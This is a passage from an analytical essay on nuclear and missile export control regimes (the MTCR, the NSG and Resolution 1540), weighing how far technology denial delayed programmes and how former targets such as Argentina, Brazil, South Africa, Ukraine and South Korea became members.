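India had no seat on the Council that year and could only write to it. Its ambassador generally supported the aim of keeping such weapons from terrorists, but objected to the Council's assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*). India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed, or outside standards that conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

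Pakistan consented by voting for the resolution, after some bargaining. Most other states had consented only to the Charter, decades earlier, which is a weak basis for saying that they agreed to these particular controls. But the Council can't write a country's export law or staff its customs posts, so each government still decides how much of the resolution to carry out.

The Security Council's 1540 Committee has worked within these limits. In late 2025 its chair announced that it had approved a guide to export controls. The guide is one of a voluntary series that governments "could take into consideration", a phrase the committee quoted from its mandate. It was the committee's first such guide, 21 years after the resolution, according to the *1540er* (2026), the newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Security Council Report (2026) found that only six of the nine expert posts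 were filled in March 2026. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032, and a comprehensive review is due in 2027.

The resolution seems to have helped the supplier regimes' reputation more than it constrained anyone. A 2022 SIPRI brief on the MTCR notes that critics have long called the regime a cartel that holds back emerging economies, but that some of these concerns appeared to fade after 2004. Once every state had to have export controls, a ready-made list saved governments from having to write their own. China's 2021 General Assembly resolution then revived the dispute.

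### Adherents

A state that follows a regime's rules as an adherent, without membership, may do so as part of a bargain, even though adherence is voluntary and so looks like the freest form of consent. In 1992 China promised to follow the MTCR's rules, and in return the United States lifted sanctions it had imposed on Chinese companies.

The MTCR created a formal procedure for adherents in 2014, but SIPRI counted only three states that had used it by the end of 2022. All of today's four adherents except Kazakhstan already had to apply the regime's list under EU law, so adherence changed little for those three. SIPRI recommends offering adherents more benefits and involvement, which suggests that the regime has so far given states little reason to sign up.

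Adherents consent to limits on what they sell, under rules they can't vote on, but they don't agree that others may refuse to sell to them. Israel and Pakistan, for example, have promised to follow the NSG's guidelines when they export, but under the same guidelines, the group's members still aren't supposed to sell either of them a reactor.

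## How far denial slows the states it targets

Pakistan and Israel both have nuclear weapons, so refusing to sell doesn't stop every determined government. It may still delay a government for years or raise the cost of its program, and suppliers who can't expect to achieve more may consider that worthwhile.

Technology denial prevents a programme if the buyer never builds the weapon but would have done so if suppliers had sold freely. It delays a programme if the buyer builds the weapon later than it would have, and burdens one if the buyer spends more money or engineers' time on the same result. Each definition compares what happened with what would have happened under free sales, which nobody can observe. Scholars can therefore look at much the same facts and disagree about whether the missile regime is a remarkable success or a dubious one.

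The faster the cost of a technology falls, the less time denial gains. Suppose the cost of building a machine at home falls by 10 percent a year as tools improve, and denial doubles that cost for one country. The country can then afford the machine about 6.6 years later than it otherwise would have (ln 2 / −ln 0.9). If the cost falls by 30 percent a year, the same doubling delays the country by only 1.9 years. The economic model in RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* leads to a similar conclusion for AI: export controls that raise the cost of acquiring a capability delay its spread for a limited time, because falling costs keep adding to the number of actors who want it and can pay.

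A single illegal sale can cut short the delay that denial achieves. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company broke the CoCom embargo by selling the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) puts the price of the nine machines at $17 million. The range at which American crews could detect Soviet submarines then fell from a hundred miles to about five, and the Pentagon estimated that making up the loss would cost $30 billion. The machines don't account for all of the loss, since John Walker, an American spying for Moscow, had also revealed how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines, but even a small share of the $30 billion would far exceed the price of the machines.

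Denial can also backfire by pushing a country to build an industry for goods it would otherwise have been content to import. The same programme can be both delayed and pushed towards self-sufficiency. For example, a country might get its first rocket engine ten years late but never need to import one again.

### Nuclear technology

Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines what its subtitle calls the "secondary effects" of controls on nuclear supply, meaning their effects on a programme they fail to stop. Koch, a political scientist, had stated the conclusion a year earlier in the title of a shorter piece: global control of nuclear exports "has slowed proliferation". Controls could do this because a government that can't order a complete enrichment plant has to buy the parts through front companies, accept worse ones, or wait while its own workshops learn to make them.

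But programmes can also be slow for reasons unrelated to suppliers, as Koch's earlier work shows. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014) modelled the course of every nuclear weapons programme that has existed. At any given time, governments with weak civilian control over the military were less likely to decide to speed up their programmes, while those with an independent nuclear agency were more likely to do so. Threats from abroad helped explain why states started programmes but mattered much less for their pace.

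Pakistan's programme shows that the time from start to first test can be a very misleading measure of how much suppliers slowed a state. By Koch's dating, Pakistan started in 1972, decided to speed up in 1975 and again in 1977, and produced weapons-grade uranium in 1983. In 1989 its leaders chose to slow down, because they thought they already had enough to deter an attack and perhaps because they wanted to reassure Washington. Pakistan didn't test until 1998. The 26 years from start to test therefore include nearly a decade after its leaders chose to slow down, which shouldn't be attributed to suppliers.

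*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) makes the best-known case that controls on nuclear technology can no longer prevent proliferation. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. Kemp concludes that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. According to MIT News' *3 questions*, Kemp's historical research shows that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

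Centrifuge plants need far less labor, space and power than earlier enrichment plants did. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp describes the American gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Twenty years later, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

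Koch and Kemp conflict less than their titles suggest, because Koch describes how controls affected programmes that governments actually ran, many of which tried to import what they needed, while Kemp describes what a government could do if it chose a simple machine and made everything itself. When the alternatives were a diffusion plant or a reprocessing plant, a country without much industry had to buy equipment from abroad, so a refusal to sell could hurt it badly. Once the basic centrifuge existed, such a country could build its own instead, though it might not choose to.

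In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, describes how Pakistan gave up a simple centrifuge design for a more complicated one. It had been planning a machine with a single rotor that spins below the speed at which it starts to vibrate dangerously. Then Abdul Qadeer Khan, who would later run Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole plans for the more complicated machine from the European enrichment company Urenco. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan switched to it anyway, and had to rework its enrichment plans and buy parts through a network of foreign suppliers. Kemp estimates that the resulting centrifuge took six years to develop, against an average of two for countries that designed simple ones themselves.

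How much of the four-year difference denial caused depends on what one compares Pakistan with. Denial clearly delayed Pakistan by years compared with buying a working plant from Urenco in 1975. Compared with sticking to its simple design, Pakistan lost most of the time by using a stolen one, and export controls mattered mainly because the stolen design needed parts that Pakistan couldn't make. These facts are compatible with both Koch's delay and Kemp's pessimism, which have opposite implications for policy toward a future government that has read Kemp.

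Khan later sold the design to Iran and Libya, which had even more trouble with it. He complained that both countries lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Because all the customers used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and in 2003 they had a ship bound for Libya intercepted after tracking its cargo from the factory. Montgomery thinks the spread of this centrifuge slowed proliferation on balance. That may be right for Iran and Libya, but North Korea, which chose Khan's superior second design, did much better and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges didn't speed it up.

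Kemp's two-year average has limits too. It comes from countries that chose to try, and a country with few good machinists might take much longer. A working centrifuge is also a long way from a plant with thousands of them, let alone a bomb. Still, Kemp examined the specific technology that matters. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, complains that studies of how close states are to a bomb have often relied on broad measures of industrial capability. A country can have steelworks and a power grid and still be years away from enriching uranium. Sagan thinks these studies led some scholars to conclude mistakenly that restricting sensitive nuclear technology had failed and would keep failing.

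### Missiles

There is much less statistical work on missiles than on nuclear weapons. *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Knox 2017), a University of Pennsylvania working paper, lists every ballistic missile that any country held in May 2017 and traces how missiles had spread over time, globally and by region. Knox concludes that the MTCR slowed the spread and kept newer missile powers to fairly basic designs. Knox also finds that a transferred missile can set off domestic development, that the regime's own members have subverted it, and that it leaves out the Middle East, where much of the demand is.

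Even if the slowdown is real, the regime may not have caused it. The MTCR began in 1987, and within five years the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union, which had supplied Scud missiles to much of the world, had collapsed. Comparing the years before and after 1987 attributes the effects of these events to the regime. It would be better to compare countries that the regime targeted with similar countries that it didn't, but it targeted nearly every country outside it. A list of what countries held in 2017 also omits missiles that they had already scrapped, which would, if anything, make the early spread look smaller than it was and so understate the slowdown.

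In *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, written for the regime's 25th anniversary, missile proliferation specialist Aaron Karp estimates that roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and that only four candidates remained in 2012: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. Karp does not think technical barriers explain the drop, because several of the countries that gave up long-range missiles went on developing space launchers, which need much of the same technology. Karp credits a growing norm against such missiles and the decline of wars between states, which made large missile forces harder to justify. On this account the regime did a good deal, mostly by persuading governments and only partly by denying them parts.

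*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018) gives the most systematic list of which states had powerful missiles and weapons of mass destruction and which did not. Ten states had both: the nine with nuclear weapons, and Syria, which had chemical ones. A second group, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, had powerful missiles but no weapons of mass destruction. The great majority of states had neither. "Powerful" here means beyond the regime's threshold of 500 kg over 300 km. Richard Speier, one of the regime's negotiators, explained that 500 kg was the weight of a crude nuclear weapon and 300 km was the strategic distance in the most compact likely theatres of nuclear war.

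Spector also lists nine successes for diplomacy based on the regime's standards, including the end of Argentina's and Brazil's missile projects and of South Africa's and Taiwan's rocket programmes. Some of the nine look weaker on inspection. Libya agreed to give up its larger missiles in 2003 but had not finished when Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. The limit on the range of South Korea's missiles rose over the years, and Washington agreed to drop it in 2021. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success, but Karp writes that China supplied them in 1992 and 1993. Spector also acknowledges that outside events, such as a new government, reduced regional tensions or the collapse of the Soviet Union, helped in virtually every case, but argues that the regime let diplomats exploit these openings.

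Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu is more sceptical about much the same cases in Arms Control Today's *LOOKING BACK*, an assessment of the regime's first twenty years. Sidhu argues that the embargo contributed in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa, but that domestic politics and better relations with neighbours mattered at least as much. Egypt had to consider its American aid, worth about $2 billion a year. Iraq left the Condor II project, which it had shared with Argentina and Egypt, to build its own missiles, and only a war and years of inspections ended that effort. Taiwan and South Korea gave up ballistic missiles and turned to cruise missiles, which exporters found harder to control.

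Both Spector and Sidhu also discuss programmes that kept going, such as India's, Israel's and North Korea's. Comparing these with the programmes that ended suggests that an embargo rarely ends a programme unless something else changes too, such as the country's government or the threat from its neighbours. Case comparisons show the order of events, so we can check whether a project stalled before or after its suppliers withdrew. But there are only about a dozen countries to compare, and several possible causes often arrived together, so even careful comparison can't fully separate them.

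Some programmes continued despite denial, and experts disagree about whether it slowed Iran's. Karp reports evidence that Iran still depended on foreign parts, including Chinese-made graphite vanes that reached it through North Korea as late as 2010. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert whom Karp cites, thinks Iran's own industry had by then advanced too far for export controls to stop it, and that imports only sped it up. If Rubin is right, export controls could still have delayed the programme by reducing those imports.

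### Did denial make some states try harder?

Sidhu thinks the MTCR may have strengthened some of the programmes it was meant to weaken. India's government justified its missile programme partly as a way to make critical components at home, so that embargoes would do less damage. Sidhu adds that Israel, India and Pakistan all carried out dramatic missile tests within about two years of the regime's creation.

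The tests are poor evidence that denial caused India to build missiles. India launched its guided missile programme in 1983, four years before the regime began, and a missile like the Agni, first tested in 1989, takes more than two years to develop. India's stated reason is better evidence, though a government defending an expensive programme has a strong incentive to blame foreigners. It is more plausible that denial led India to put more effort into local components than that it caused India to build missiles at all.

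Statistical work on nuclear programmes gives the backfire argument some support. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) compares the risks and rewards of the policies that governments use against other states' nuclear programmes. Some of the most prominent coercive policies carried the greatest risk of backfiring, while offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects. But Petrovics warns against judging threats or incentives as a group, since results differ from policy to policy. Findings about coercion in general are therefore weak evidence about the effect of refusing an export licence. Governments also tend to reserve their harshest measures for the states least likely to give in, which makes it harder to judge those measures by their results.

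### States that never wanted it much

The biggest problem with the claim that denial prevents weapons is that the countries that gave up may not have wanted them much. Montgomery suggests that weak motivation kept Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany at the stage of exploring nuclear weapons, and helped to keep Brazil and Argentina from going much further. If so, suppliers who take credit for these cases are overstating the effect of denial.

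This objection is good, but weaker than it looks. Suppose that building a weapon costs 5 and that denial raises the cost to 7. Denial then changes the outcome only for countries that value the weapon at between 5 and 7. A country that values it at 3 wouldn't build it anyway, and one that values it at 10 still would. So the countries that denial stops will always be fairly lukewarm, and showing that a country was lukewarm doesn't show that denial was irrelevant. That depends on whether the country valued the weapon at 3 or at 6, which archives rarely settle and its leaders may not have known themselves.

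Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions have also had successes that leave no trace. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, governments that depended on the United States have had good reason not to start a weapons programme. Those that started one anyway mostly had little to lose, so sanctions failed against them. Scholars who looked only at sanctions that Washington had imposed therefore concluded that sanctions don't work. Export controls could have similar unseen successes if they deter buyers from applying.

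Counting every abandoned programme overstates the suppliers' effect, while counting only the programmes they fought understates it. Even if Miller is right about the hidden success, it is hard to tell how much of it the supplier regimes caused, because the NSG appeared at about the same time as the American sanctions laws. MacDonald points out this difficulty in a review of Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

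Delay is easier to study than prevention because researchers can observe it in countries that clearly wanted the technology and eventually got it, as India did with rocket engines.

### India's cryogenic engine

Spector's list of successes includes slowing India's development of long-range rockets in the 1990s. The most famous episode concerned a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. It gets more push from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, so it suits the top stage of a rocket carrying heavy satellites to high orbits. It is very hard to build because the hydrogen must stay below −253 °C until it reaches a combustion chamber at around 3,000 °C.

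The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted such an engine for a new launcher, the GSLV. By Indian accounts, American and French companies also made offers, but ISRO chose Glavkosmos, the Soviet space export agency, whose offer was cheaper and included teaching ISRO to make the engine.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1991 | ISRO orders two engines from Glavkosmos, with the technology to make more |
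| May 1992 | The United States imposes two-year sanctions on both organisations |
| July 1993 | Russia agrees to withhold the technology |
| Winter 1993–94 | ISRO and Glavkosmos revise the contract to cover finished rocket stages only, seven in the end |
| 1994 | India starts a project to build its own engine |
| April 2001 | The GSLV first flies, with a Russian upper stage |
| April 2010 | The first flight of the Indian engine fails |
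| January 2014 | The Indian engine puts a satellite into orbit |

Washington's legal case was simple, because Russia's deal with India covered both a Category I item and the means of making it. Russia was not yet a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but American sanctions law applied to foreign companies. In return for Russia's cooperation, Washington also gave it access to the American satellite launch market and a paid part in the American space station programme, both worth far more to Russia than the Indian contract.

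Comparison with France and Japan suggests that this delayed India by 10 to 17 years. France took about six years to develop its first cryogenic engine, which flew in 1979, and Japan took about nine, ending in 1986. If India had started in January 1991 with Russian teachers and needed the same time, it would have flown its own engine between 1997 and 2000. It succeeded in 2014, 14 to 17 years later. If the delay is measured to the failed flight of 2010 instead, it is 10 to 13 years.

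Those figures are closer to a ceiling than to a best estimate. About three years went on the failed deal, between the first contract and the start of the Indian project. Denial clearly caused that loss. The Indian project then took twenty years, 11 to 14 more than the French or the Japanese one. Denial explains part of this as well, because the whole point of the contract was to spare Indian engineers from working everything out for themselves. But there were other causes:

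- India chose an engine of the Russian type, which feeds its burnt propellant back through the main chamber. This is more efficient than the first French and Japanese engines and considerably harder to get right.
- In November 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led ISRO's cryogenic work, on charges of selling secrets. Federal investigators found the charges false in 1996, but the affair cost the project its leader.
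- Seven Russian stages meant that the GSLV could fly without an Indian engine, which made finishing one less urgent.
- After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the United States restricted exports to ISRO again. This was also denial, but the cancelled contract was not its cause.

It seems reasonable to guess that losing the Russian technology alone delayed ISRO by five to ten years. This is only a guess because nobody knows how quickly ISRO would have learned from Glavkosmos. The arrest, for example, might have disrupted a joint project just as badly.

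The delay in launching satellites was shorter than the delay in making the engine. ISRO had hoped to fly the GSLV in the mid-1990s, and with Russian stages it flew perhaps five or six years late. In the meantime, India bought launches abroad, mostly from Europe. It eventually acquired the industry that the sanctions were supposed to deny it. A second, larger Indian cryogenic engine flew in 2017, and no foreign supplier can now ground India's heavy rockets by withholding engines. The sanctions only partly backfired, though, because the original contract would also have taught India to make engines, and sooner.

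It is much less clear that the sanctions slowed any missile. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so it is a poor fuel for a missile that has to be ready to fire. India's Agni missiles burn solid fuel. Washington pressed India about those separately, and India didn't test one between 1994 and 1999. That pause is probably a better example of what Spector has in mind. In April 2012 India tested the Agni-5, which Karp credits with a range of about 5,000 km, nearly two years before the cryogenic engine's first successful flight.

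American officials could answer that ISRO would have learned skills from Russia that apply to any large rocket, such as making high-speed pumps and welding exotic alloys. They could also say that the real target was Russia, which in the early 1990s was short of money and had many rockets to sell. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995, but Karp cites later evidence that North Korea's missiles relied on Russian supplies and technology, and calls Russia's compliance "dubious".

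## How former targets became members

Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Ukraine and South Korea belong to both regimes, although the United States once worked to stop or limit missile programs in all five. Admitting such a country turns a possible outside seller into a member that follows the rules. A government that used to call the regime a cartel also has less reason to attack the control lists once it helps to write them. The drawback is that each new member gets a veto.

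Brazil and Argentina used their membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to influence its rules in 2011, when the group tightened the conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. As outsiders, they could only have complained about the change. Many members wanted to require buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Brazil and Argentina hadn't accepted it. The final text lets a buyer rely for the time being on a regional inspection arrangement, such as the one the two countries run together.

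### The price of entry

The NSG's members consider five main factors when deciding whether to admit a state, according to their history of the group, which the IAEA published. An applicant should be able to supply listed goods, or at least have them pass through its territory. It should follow the guidelines, have an export control law that puts them into effect, and support non-proliferation generally. It should also comply fully with the NPT, a regional nuclear-free-zone treaty or something equivalent. Members only have to consider these factors, so they can reject a state that satisfies all five or admit one that does not.

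The treaty factor leaves room for states outside the NPT. Brazil joined the NSG in 1996 while still outside the NPT, which it had traditionally opposed as discriminatory, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Brazil Near to Signing NPT* (1997) notes. It had completed its ratification of Latin America's nuclear-free-zone treaty in 1994, and it joined the NPT only in 1998.

The MTCR's *Membership* page mentions an applicant's export controls, its commitment to non-proliferation and what it would add to the common effort. Teams from four member governments may visit the applicant's capital. The regime has no observer status, so a successful applicant goes from having no part in decisions to having a veto over them.

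None of this requires a state to give up its own missiles, but the United States, which could block any applicant, demanded it. The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993) offered support to countries that would accept international non-proliferation standards, enforce export controls and "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". It also ruled out American support for space launchers in any country outside the regime. Members could request parts for peaceful launchers, which Washington would consider case by case.

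The regime's guidelines promise members no special access to technology, but this policy gave them some. American sanctions law gave them another advantage. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) explains that the law applied when one non-participant sold controlled goods to another. A country with a rocket industry could therefore join both to buy parts and to protect its companies from sanctions. The policy was also unequal, since the United States, Britain and France kept their own long-range missiles, and Russia kept its missiles when it joined in 1995.

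### Five entries compared

| | Joined (missile / nuclear) | Washington demanded | It offered | The state kept | Changing at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 / 1994 | All Condor II parts and drawings | Sponsorship; computers, nuclear and guidance technology | Freedom to build civilian rockets | Civilian rule since 1983; economic crisis |
| Brazil | 1995 / 1996 | End of its ballistic missile projects; export controls | A sanctions waiver; possible launcher parts | Its space launcher | Civilian control of the space programme |
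| South Africa | 1995 / 1995 | End of its long-range missile and launcher; demolition of plants | Money for demolition; use of foreign launchers | Its satellite work | Nuclear disarmament; majority rule in 1994 |
| Ukraine | 1998 / 1996 | End of offensive missiles, later dropped; no turbines for Iran | Sponsorship; nuclear cooperation | Hundreds of Scuds; its rocket industry | Independence; removal of Soviet warheads |
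| South Korea | 2001 / 1995 | A 300 km limit on military missiles | An increase from 180 km | Missiles up to the limit; space launchers | Democracy since 1987; a growing North Korean threat |

Several of these countries became democracies as the Cold War was ending, so their dates of entry alone are weak evidence of why they joined. The decisions each government had made before suppliers pressured it or offered it membership are better evidence.

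#### Argentina

Argentina's Condor II missile was meant to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. According to NTI, Iraq agreed to provide just over three quarters of the money and Egypt served as a middleman. The civilian government elected in 1983 kept the project going, partly because it attracted European technology and foreign cash.

From 1987 the missile regime covered many of the project's suppliers, in West Germany, France and Italy. In 1988 American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist with conspiring to export materials for the project. Iraq withdrew its funding in 1989, after its war with Iran and a dip in oil prices, and Egypt also left. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimates that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue alone. Inflation there had reached 40 percent a month, and the missile had never been flight-tested.

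Argentina would have struggled to finish the missile even without American efforts and the regime. Robert Walpole, an American intelligence official, therefore gave them too much credit when he later told the Senate that they "worked extremely well and put a stop to the program" (NTI 2010). Their effect on what happened to the hardware is clearer.

President Carlos Menem told Washington in 1990 that Argentina's missile programme was over, but hard-line air force officers kept key parts out of a shipment that left for disposal in January 1993. The United States had offered to sponsor Argentina's membership if it handed over everything. In mid-September the government sent the missing guidance systems, computers and launching equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993). The offer helped a civilian president overcome his own air force.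 It is also much harder to restart a missile project after shipping its parts abroad than after only cancelling it.

Raúl Alfonsín, Menem's predecessor, criticized the exchange in 1997, when Brazil was about to launch its own rocket, calling the cancellation a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture."

#### Brazil

Brazil wanted to put small satellites into orbit with a launcher called the VLS, which it developed from research rockets. Brazilian companies also based ballistic missiles on those research rockets, and the armed forces ran the space programme, so suppliers had good reason to doubt that the programme was purely civilian. In 1989 the United States persuaded France not to approve the sale to Brazil of rocket motors and the means of making them.

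This embargo probably did change Brazilian policy. Bowen (1996), in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*, reports that it had nearly halted the VLS, mainly because Brazil couldn't get guidance technology. Bowen also credits better relations with Argentina and Brazil's hope for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and traces the change ultimately to the move from military to civilian rule under the 1988 constitution. But the new constitution doesn't explain why Brazil adopted the regime's rules in particular, whereas wanting to save its launcher would have given the government a direct reason to adopt them.

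In 1994 Brazil put a civilian agency in charge of space and promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Senate passed an export control law on 5 October 1995, and the regime's members admitted Brazil six days later, on condition that it had ended one company's series of ballistic missile projects. The United States had meanwhile found that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil, and waived the sanctions that US law required.

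Brazil kept its VLS launcher, which mattered a great deal to it. A summary of a cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) calls the space programme the most sensitive issue in talks with a visiting delegation from the regime. But the launcher failed in flight in 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 a rocket exploded on the pad and killed 21 people. Brazil eventually abandoned the launcher, which never put a satellite into orbit. Membership let other countries sell Brazil technology but didn't oblige them to, and it couldn't make up for the years the programme had lost.

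#### South Africa

President F. W. de Klerk halted South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in 1989, as the war in neighbouring Angola was winding down. This was the country's largest decision, and it came before the pressure over missiles began. South Africa also tested a large missile that year, a modified version of Israel's Jericho, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Missile and Nuclear Milestones*. Without a nuclear warhead, the missile had lost most of its purpose.

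Even so, the order of events on missiles fits the view that pressure mattered. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over South Africa's missile trade with Israel. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the collaboration ended in 1992 and that South Africa agreed in 1993 to stop developing long-range missiles and space rockets. The approaching change of government is another possible cause. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993) warned that the African National Congress could use the rocket to dominate neighbouring states or sell it. That was speculation by an advocacy group, but similar fears may have influenced officials in both countries.

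American pressure best explains why South Africa demolished its rocket sites. In 1994 it agreed to destroy the plants where it was building large space rockets, and Washington committed $500,000 to removing the buildings at one test site. In return, the agreement let South Africa temporarily bring in foreign rockets to launch satellites, if both sides agreed this wouldn't spread missile technology. Members admitted the country after it had demolished its main rocket sites. South Africa's first satellite went up in 1999 on an American rocket.

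No principle easily explains why Brazil kept its space launcher and South Africa did not. South Africa's was closely related to a long-range missile, but Brazilian companies had also been turning space rockets into weapons. American officials also disagreed about how dangerous launchers were. Bowen (1997) describes a US intelligence estimate that converting a launcher into an intercontinental missile would be about as hard as building such a missile domestically. Congress's auditors objected that the estimate had presented assumptions like this one as facts.

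#### Ukraine

Suppliers worried as much about what Ukraine might sell as about what it might build. Ukraine had inherited one of the largest missile industries in the former Soviet Union and was short of money. *U.S. Missile Nonproliferation Strategy Toward the NIS and China* (Zaborsky 1997) also points to the country's lack of comprehensive export controls.

Ukraine rejected the American demand that new members of the Missile Technology Control Regime give up their offensive missiles. In March 1998 the United States agreed to let Ukraine join and keep its hundreds of Scuds, according to the Arms Control Association. During the same talks, Ukraine announced that it would not supply turbines for Iran's Bushehr reactor. It therefore gained its place in the missile regime partly by giving up a nuclear sale. Two months later the United States and Ukraine signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

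The last Soviet strategic warheads left Ukraine in June 1996 under a separate bargain, so the regime was not responsible for their removal. Membership was supposed to bring Ukraine's exporters under control, but the record is mixed. Around 2001, when Ukraine was already a member, smugglers shipped Soviet-made cruise missiles from Ukraine to China and Iran. The Arms Control Association reports that the smugglers forged documents, though a Ukrainian legislator claimed that the previous president had approved the deals.

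#### South Korea

According to Ozga, South Korea's 1978 missile test was one of the events that first alarmed Washington about missiles in developing countries. The following year, Seoul accepted a 180 km limit on the range of its missiles. It did so because of its alliance with Washington, eight years before the Missile Technology Control Regime existed.

In January 2001, after North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan, the United States agreed that South Korea could build missiles that carried 500 kg up to 300 km. South Korea joined the MTCR two months later and, unlike the other four, was allowed to build longer-range missiles than before. It also kept its plans for a space launcher, and Russia later sold it the complete first stage of a rocket that reached orbit in 2013.

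Later entrants had to give up less to join. Argentina and South Africa gave up nearly everything, Brazil kept a launcher, Ukraine kept missiles, and South Korea was allowed longer-range ones. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the members seem to have conceded more when they needed the newcomer more. Ukraine, for example, could have done far more damage as an independent seller than South Africa could.

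### China

China applied to both regimes in 2004. The NSG admitted it in May, but the missile regime did not. China had a fairly good case on nuclear exports, since it had joined the NPT in 1992 and the Zangger Committee in 1997. When it entered the NSG, it also agreed to make full-scope safeguards a condition of its sales, a requirement it had long resisted.

China's record on its missile promises was worse. It pledged in 1992 to follow the regime's rules, promised in 2000 not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and published its own export control list in 2002. The United States still kept sanctioning Chinese companies for missile sales. China remains bound only by its own pledges, which it interprets for itself.

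The two decisions allow a rough comparison of how China behaved as a member and as an outsider. As an NSG member, it kept building reactors in Pakistan despite the full-scope condition, arguing that an agreement from before 2004 covered them. The United States accepted this argument for one reactor but not for the later ones. Outside the missile regime, China has sold armed drones to countries that members had refused to supply, and *The MTCR at 30* (van Ham 2017) says this happened in many cases.

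Joining the NSG doesn't seem to have changed what China was willing to sell to a country it cared about. But China did have to defend the Pakistani reactors as exceptions to a rule it had accepted, whereas it didn't have to explain its drone sales to the members of the MTCR, which it hasn't joined. This is a real gain, but a small one compared with the permanent veto China acquired, which it has since used to keep India out of the NSG.

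Russia's early years in the missile regime also suggest that admission alone wouldn't have ended China's sales. Within months of Russia's entry in 1995, according to the Carnegie Endowment, reports appeared of Russian missile guidance equipment in Jordan, bound for Iraq. About a year after its entry, Israeli reports said that Russian organisations were helping Iran develop ballistic missiles.

Countries have the most reason to make concessions before they join. Argentina handed over its missing parts while its membership was still in doubt. After a country joins, the other members have to rely on embarrassment or on pressure from individual governments.

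### Does a larger club work less well?

Van Ham argues that the missile regime's seven founders implicitly agreed on which countries to worry about, and that today's members do not. Some may have joined mainly to enter the space launch market. As members' interests diverge, updating the rules becomes harder.

Consensus gets harder as a group adds members. If each member independently had a 1 percent chance of blocking any given proposal, a group of seven would pass 93 percent of proposals, a group of 35 would pass 70 percent, and a group of 48 would pass 62 percent. But governments don't decide independently, and EU members in particular tend to agree with one another. A small EU state therefore adds less risk of deadlock than a large country with rivals inside the group.

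In *Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?* (2004), Gahlaut and Zaborsky find that many members of the two regimes have no nuclear or missile programme, even a civilian one, and nothing to export. They think that mixing suppliers with non-suppliers has become counterproductive under the consensus rule, and recommend admitting only active exporters.

The proposal would make the groups smaller, but it would shut out countries such as Ireland and New Zealand, which cited fear of becoming transit points as a reason to join the missile regime. Such countries could follow the rules as adherents, without a veto, though few have chosen to. The members hardest to reach agreement with are often those whose sales matter most, so the proposal also wouldn't remove the most consequential vetoes. Russia, China and Ukraine are all active exporters.

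The Arms Control Association suggests changing the voting rules instead. Members would decide some questions, such as procedural ones, by a simple or two-thirds majority, and would admit new members by published criteria so that no member could block an applicant over an unrelated dispute. This would address the problem more directly than a smaller membership would. But members would have to adopt the new rules by consensus, and a government that finds its veto useful has little reason to agree.

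## India's partial accommodation

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up missile projects before the regimes admitted them. India kept its missiles and its nuclear weapons, never signed the NPT, and in September 2008 still got the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to lift their ban on selling it reactors and fuel. It has since joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and two other export control regimes. But the NSG, which suppliers founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, has not admitted India.

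### What India promised and what it kept

In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (July 2005), Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to work with allies "to adjust international regimes" so that India could trade freely in civil nuclear goods. Singh promised that India would accept the same responsibilities as other leading nuclear countries, such as the United States. This standard favoured India, because the United States chooses which of its plants inspectors may visit, while an ordinary NPT party must open them all.

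| India promised to | What this changed |
|---|---|
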